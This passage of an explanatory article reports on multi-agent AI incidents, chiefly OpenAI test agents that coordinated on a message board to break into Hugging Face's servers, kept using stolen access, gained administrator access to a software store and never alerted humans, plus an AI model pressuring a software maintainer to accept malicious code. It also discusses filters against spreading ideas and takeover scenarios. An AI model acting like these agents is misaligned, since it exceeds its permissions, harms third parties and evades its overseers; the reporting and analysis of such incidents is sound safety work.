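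Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that concluded the activity was malicious and declined to take part. Another avoided commands that could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines, but kept using its stolen access. A third asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset. Another agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the agent that had asked seems to have obeyed.

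The veto shows that a second agent can sometimes prevent a harmful step. But agents treated the board as an authority even though its members were other agents taking part in the same misconduct. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did. Some thought it wasn't their job or saw no easy way to do it.

### What ended the attack

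At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the main organisers of the attack. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but think an outside process probably ended the agents' runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Some noticed that their passwords had stopped working and decided to wait.

Failure did play some part in the decline. Wijk and colleagues attribute the drop in attacks on 12 July partly to the lack of useful information about the scorer. But failure led some of the remaining agents to turn back to OpenAI's software store, and they gained administrator access to it on 13 July.

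An earlier group of agents had come closer to stopping itself. OpenAI traces the first message boards to May, when agents with impossible training tasks began leaving notes for each other. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents that were using the software store for messages and as a way into other systems, but the staff on call advised there was no need to stop the run. The agents then sent the store so much traffic that it crashed on 4 July.

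That crash interrupted the agents' activity, but people had to intervene to keep it from resuming. OpenAI's staff investigated, took the store offline and installed a clean copy. Testing resumed on 7 July, and new agents started another message board the next day. The main model behind the new board had been in training while agents were using the earlier one, so wiping the old messages may not have removed the model's tendency to look for a message board.

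Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. The company detected suspicious activity on its own systems only on 19 July and began to contain it the next day. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some passwords and found that they had already been revoked.

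### How harmful ideas spread

On the morning of 11 July, about a fifth of the agents on the message board were working on the Hugging Face attack. After one of them confirmed that it could read files on the company's servers, the share rose to more than 90 percent within hours. Agents that reached the board during the attack usually joined in soon afterwards.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, a researcher at the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes two ways harmful behavior can appear across many agents. Harmful ideas may pass from one agent to another, or something in a shared environment may affect many agents in the same way. The distinction is hard to draw in the Hugging Face case because about 95 percent of the agents ran on the same model. Two of them invented personal mailboxes on the board within about five hours of each other, apparently independently.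 Some of the agents that joined the attack may likewise have responded to the same opportunity without much persuasion.

Agents usually found the board while looking for ways to cheat, so they were not a random sample, and Anderson suggests they may have been unusually receptive. OpenAI believes training agents to take orders from other agents also made them more willing to defer to the group.

Anderson reports that Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied the spread of bad ideas among agents and found the risks easy to mitigate at present. If each affected agent passes an idea to an average of two others, the idea can spread through the whole group. A filter that blocks 60 percent of these transfers lowers that average to 0.8, and one affected agent then leads to an average of 1/(1 − 0.8), or five, affected agents in total, including the first.

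But a filter can only stop an idea it recognises, and one missed post on a message board can reach hundreds of agents. The people in charge also have to know there are messages to filter. Some of OpenAI's staff had noticed the earlier board by late June, but OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still didn't know about it in early July. Anderson suggests that the reassuring results may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would spread in a real group. Other researchers are studying hidden associations in ordinary-looking text, which would be much harder to detect.

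### How representative are these cases?

Both cases came from conditions that made escalation more likely. Anthropic deliberately gave its agents incompatible jobs and enough access to interfere with each other. Two server agents with a shared goal would have less reason to do so, but a company could create the same conflict by telling one to cut costs and the other to keep every service fast.

OpenAI's agents were working on hacking tasks, some of which were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that they also ran with reduced safeguards. The company had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity so that it could measure the models' capabilities. Its technical report states that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues also think the missing filters would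 probably have blocked many of the actions, though they did not test this.

Most of the agents never joined the attack. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000, the 1,200 on the message board were at most 6 percent of them. The others may never have found the board, so this percentage doesn't show how many refused. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 percent took part.

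The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another incident in August. According to Anderson, during a cybersecurity test Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. Copies of the model also used public code repositories to coordinate between separate runs. This is further evidence that unauthorised cooperation isn't limited to OpenAI's models, but Anderson considers it less serious than the Hugging Face case. The August incident also doesn't show that a mistaken belief caused the behaviour.

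These incidents became public because something went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often agent loops escalate. They are better evidence against the claim that failed self-correction is a reliable brake, because a reliable brake would have to work under unfavourable conditions too.

### What the incident says about future agents

Speaking for herself rather than METR, Cotra considers the incident a major warning. She felt that, compared with publicly known cases of cheating from six months earlier, it was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She worries that agents could soon keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company and recruit later, stronger models to it. She thinks they will probably be able to set one up within about six months, which is a much weaker claim than predicting a takeover by then.

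Others see less sinister motives. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own investigation, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was exploring what it could do, somewhat cautiously. On this reading, the agents were trying very hard to complete a task, and communication and deception happened to be useful. If so, better isolation and clearer limits on the task might prevent a repeat.

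Anderson worries that groups like this will tend towards more ambitious goals, because an agent with an ambitious goal has more reason to recruit others. He admits that the evidence from Hugging Face is mixed, since the group kept to the modest aim of passing its test. He also argues that any process that removes groups of agents will leave behind the most persistent ones. If he is right, burning out could remove the groups that give up easily and leave those that are harder to stop.
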